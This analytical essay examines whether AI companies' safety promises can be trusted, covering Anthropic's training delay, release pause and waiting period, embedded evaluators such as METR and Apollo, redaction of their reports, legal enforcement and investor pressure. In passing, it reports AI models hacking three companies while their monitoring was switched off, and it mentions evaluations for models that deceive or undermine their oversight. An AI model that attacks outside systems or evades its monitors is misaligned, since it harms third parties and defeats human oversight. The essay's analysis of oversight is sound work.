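On November 30 Amodei listed several steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. One was to delay pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026) says in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if the work wasn't ready.

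Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that the pause will last until the company improves its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to misuse a model. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

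In the most unusual step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

People disagree about how much these steps slow AI down. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that the pre-training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

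Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates depend on a speculative model of how AI will improve itself, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The comparison between the steps is probably more reliable than the number of days.

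In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude models to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

| Step | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a model it had planned to launch | That it never went on sale, but not the test results |
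| Anthropic delayed pre-training | Some of its lead | Little, unless they work inside the company |
| Anthropic paused general releases | Sales of new models | Whether a new model goes on sale |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait | Up to two weeks of faster research per model | Little, unless they work inside the company |
| Anthropic moved staff to safety | Slower work on new capabilities | Little, apart from staff accounts |

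Even an insider could find it hard to check whether Anthropic kept to the waiting period, because Anthropic decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and the same experiment can serve both safety and capability research. For example, a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could help staff catch deception and also make the next model more capable.

Parekh notes that Amodei presented the steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. That was honest and avoids another broken pledge, but it also leaves Anthropic free to stop whenever it likes. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it no choice.

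In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and in November it delayed training anyway. A company can evidently slow down without having promised to. But without the promise, any further delay by Anthropic will depend on what its leaders want at the time, and people who distrust those leaders have little reason to count on one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's internal systems, similar to an employee's. Governments supervise the largest banks in much the same way, by stationing examiners there.

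Evaluators used to test a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Inspectors who see only the public version would also miss it if a company runs its own copies of a model with fewer safeguards than customers get. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) notes that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards during the test that led to the attack, and that Anthropic's models lacked their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies.

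In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

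OpenAI followed in November with a smaller arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

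On September 12, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's plan, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access", but the assessors got less than that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee who wasn't on an approved list contacted Apollo's team, the team had to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

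OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. On the evidence so far, he is right, because assessors who can't speak freely to staff or read their messages don't have the access an employee has.

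The episode partly supports Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. OpenAI quickly copied Anthropic by promising access, but took longer to provide it.

Companies have some legitimate reasons for limiting what evaluators see. A rival would gain a great deal from Anthropic's training methods, and evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed on its website that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

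### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, and its best guess was that the claim was correct.

METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That main reason holds only while the models remain this limited, and METR reported two weeks later that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

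METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Some of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought too highly of Anthropic's monitoring. METR couldn't publish the omitted examples, but it could tell people that they made the monitoring look worse. This is an improvement over a system in which only the company knows what it has left out.

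### Does access make a promise credible?

People who distrust a company have to decide whether they can trust its evaluator instead. METR has some claim to independence. It took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, although it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need any one company's money. A sceptic might still worry that evaluators and developers belong to the same small professional community, since METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

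METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its finances are. It publicly called Anthropic's case inadequate and said the company had understated how fast its research was moving. These criticisms show that METR did not simply endorse the company's claims, though outsiders can't know whether it softened anything to keep its access.

Companies' power to redact is a bigger problem. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions and thought that none hid much that the public needed to know. By November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, so the public learned least about the most important question. This doesn't prove that Anthropic had become more secretive, because the speed of its research is a more commercially sensitive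 subject.

When a company can redact an outside evaluator's report, the evaluator's right to describe what is missing limits the damage. A published report may be worse than useless if the evaluator has to stay silent about the cuts. But if evaluators can disclose how much evidence on a topic was removed and still give their conclusion, readers know roughly how worried to be. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI to explain the limits on its work.

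All of this still depends on the company's consent, because the company chooses the evaluators and can decline to renew their access. Expelling METR after a critical report would attract embarrassing attention, which gives the company some reason not to do it. But the company could attract much less attention by letting a four-month pilot expire or replacing a demanding evaluator with a more agreeable one.

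Embedded access adds more credibility to a company's statements about the present than to its promises about the future. METR's staff could tell the public in January whether Anthropic had finished its security work before it resumed pre-training, but they couldn't make Anthropic wait until the work was done. Someone who doubts the company's motives can reasonably believe METR's account of what is happening now and still expect the company to change course when its promises become harder to keep.

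### Promises in law

A government can remove the company's right to refuse. Amodei's proposed law would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and Anthropic had already asked in June for developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Under such a law, a company could no longer end an evaluator's access because it disliked a report. The law would still have to specify who chooses the evaluators and who settles disputes about redactions. Otherwise, the company would keep much of its current influence.

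Existing state laws make it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated one of these laws, California's SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework seemed to require. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. A year earlier, this dispute over the framework's wording would have put only OpenAI's reputation at risk.

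If a law requires a company to keep its safety promises, the company can still comply by promising less. Anthropic's pledge to pause was in its voluntary policy rather than the more limited framework required by law, so the company could remove the pledge without breaking the law.

Gallagher suggests copying financial auditing. In the United States, auditors check public companies against accounting rules written by an independent board of experts rather than by the companies themselves. A federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of meeting them. However, accountants had centuries of practice before anyone wrote those accounting rules, while AI evaluators still disagree about what a safe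 test result looks like.

A legally binding promise also achieves little if nobody can check whether the company is keeping it. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that its nonprofit parent would keep control of safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the change, found early signs that the nonprofit wasn't exercising the oversight the agreements called for and might lack the staff and access to do so. It also acknowledged that much of the relevant information wasn't public. The attorneys general can demand that information, which makes these commitments stronger than a promise in a blog post, but the public can't tell whether anyone is enforcing them.

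### Promises on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and the risk of investor lawsuits may make the company more careful about what it says. Shortly before the share sale, it amended its filing to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But METR's findings had appeared five days earlier, so the risk of lawsuits may not have prompted the amendment.

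Shareholders may also press a company to release models sooner. Anthropic's founders have partly protected it from this. Fortune reported in October that a trust elects most of the board, and that a company held by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Other investors can't order Anthropic to release a model it has delayed, but they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive to raise money for computing power and reduce the wealth of staff who hold its stock.

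The first test of how investors react to a delay seemed to go well. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. But a rumour that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in code-breaking was spreading at the same time, which may be why investors were buying. Six weeks is also a short delay, and nobody yet knows how investors would react if Anthropic gave up a year of sales.

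Securities law protects investors rather than the public. If Anthropic hid a dangerous flaw and its share price fell when the flaw became public, shareholders could sue over the statement that misled them, but a hospital that the model had attacked would have to rely on a different law.
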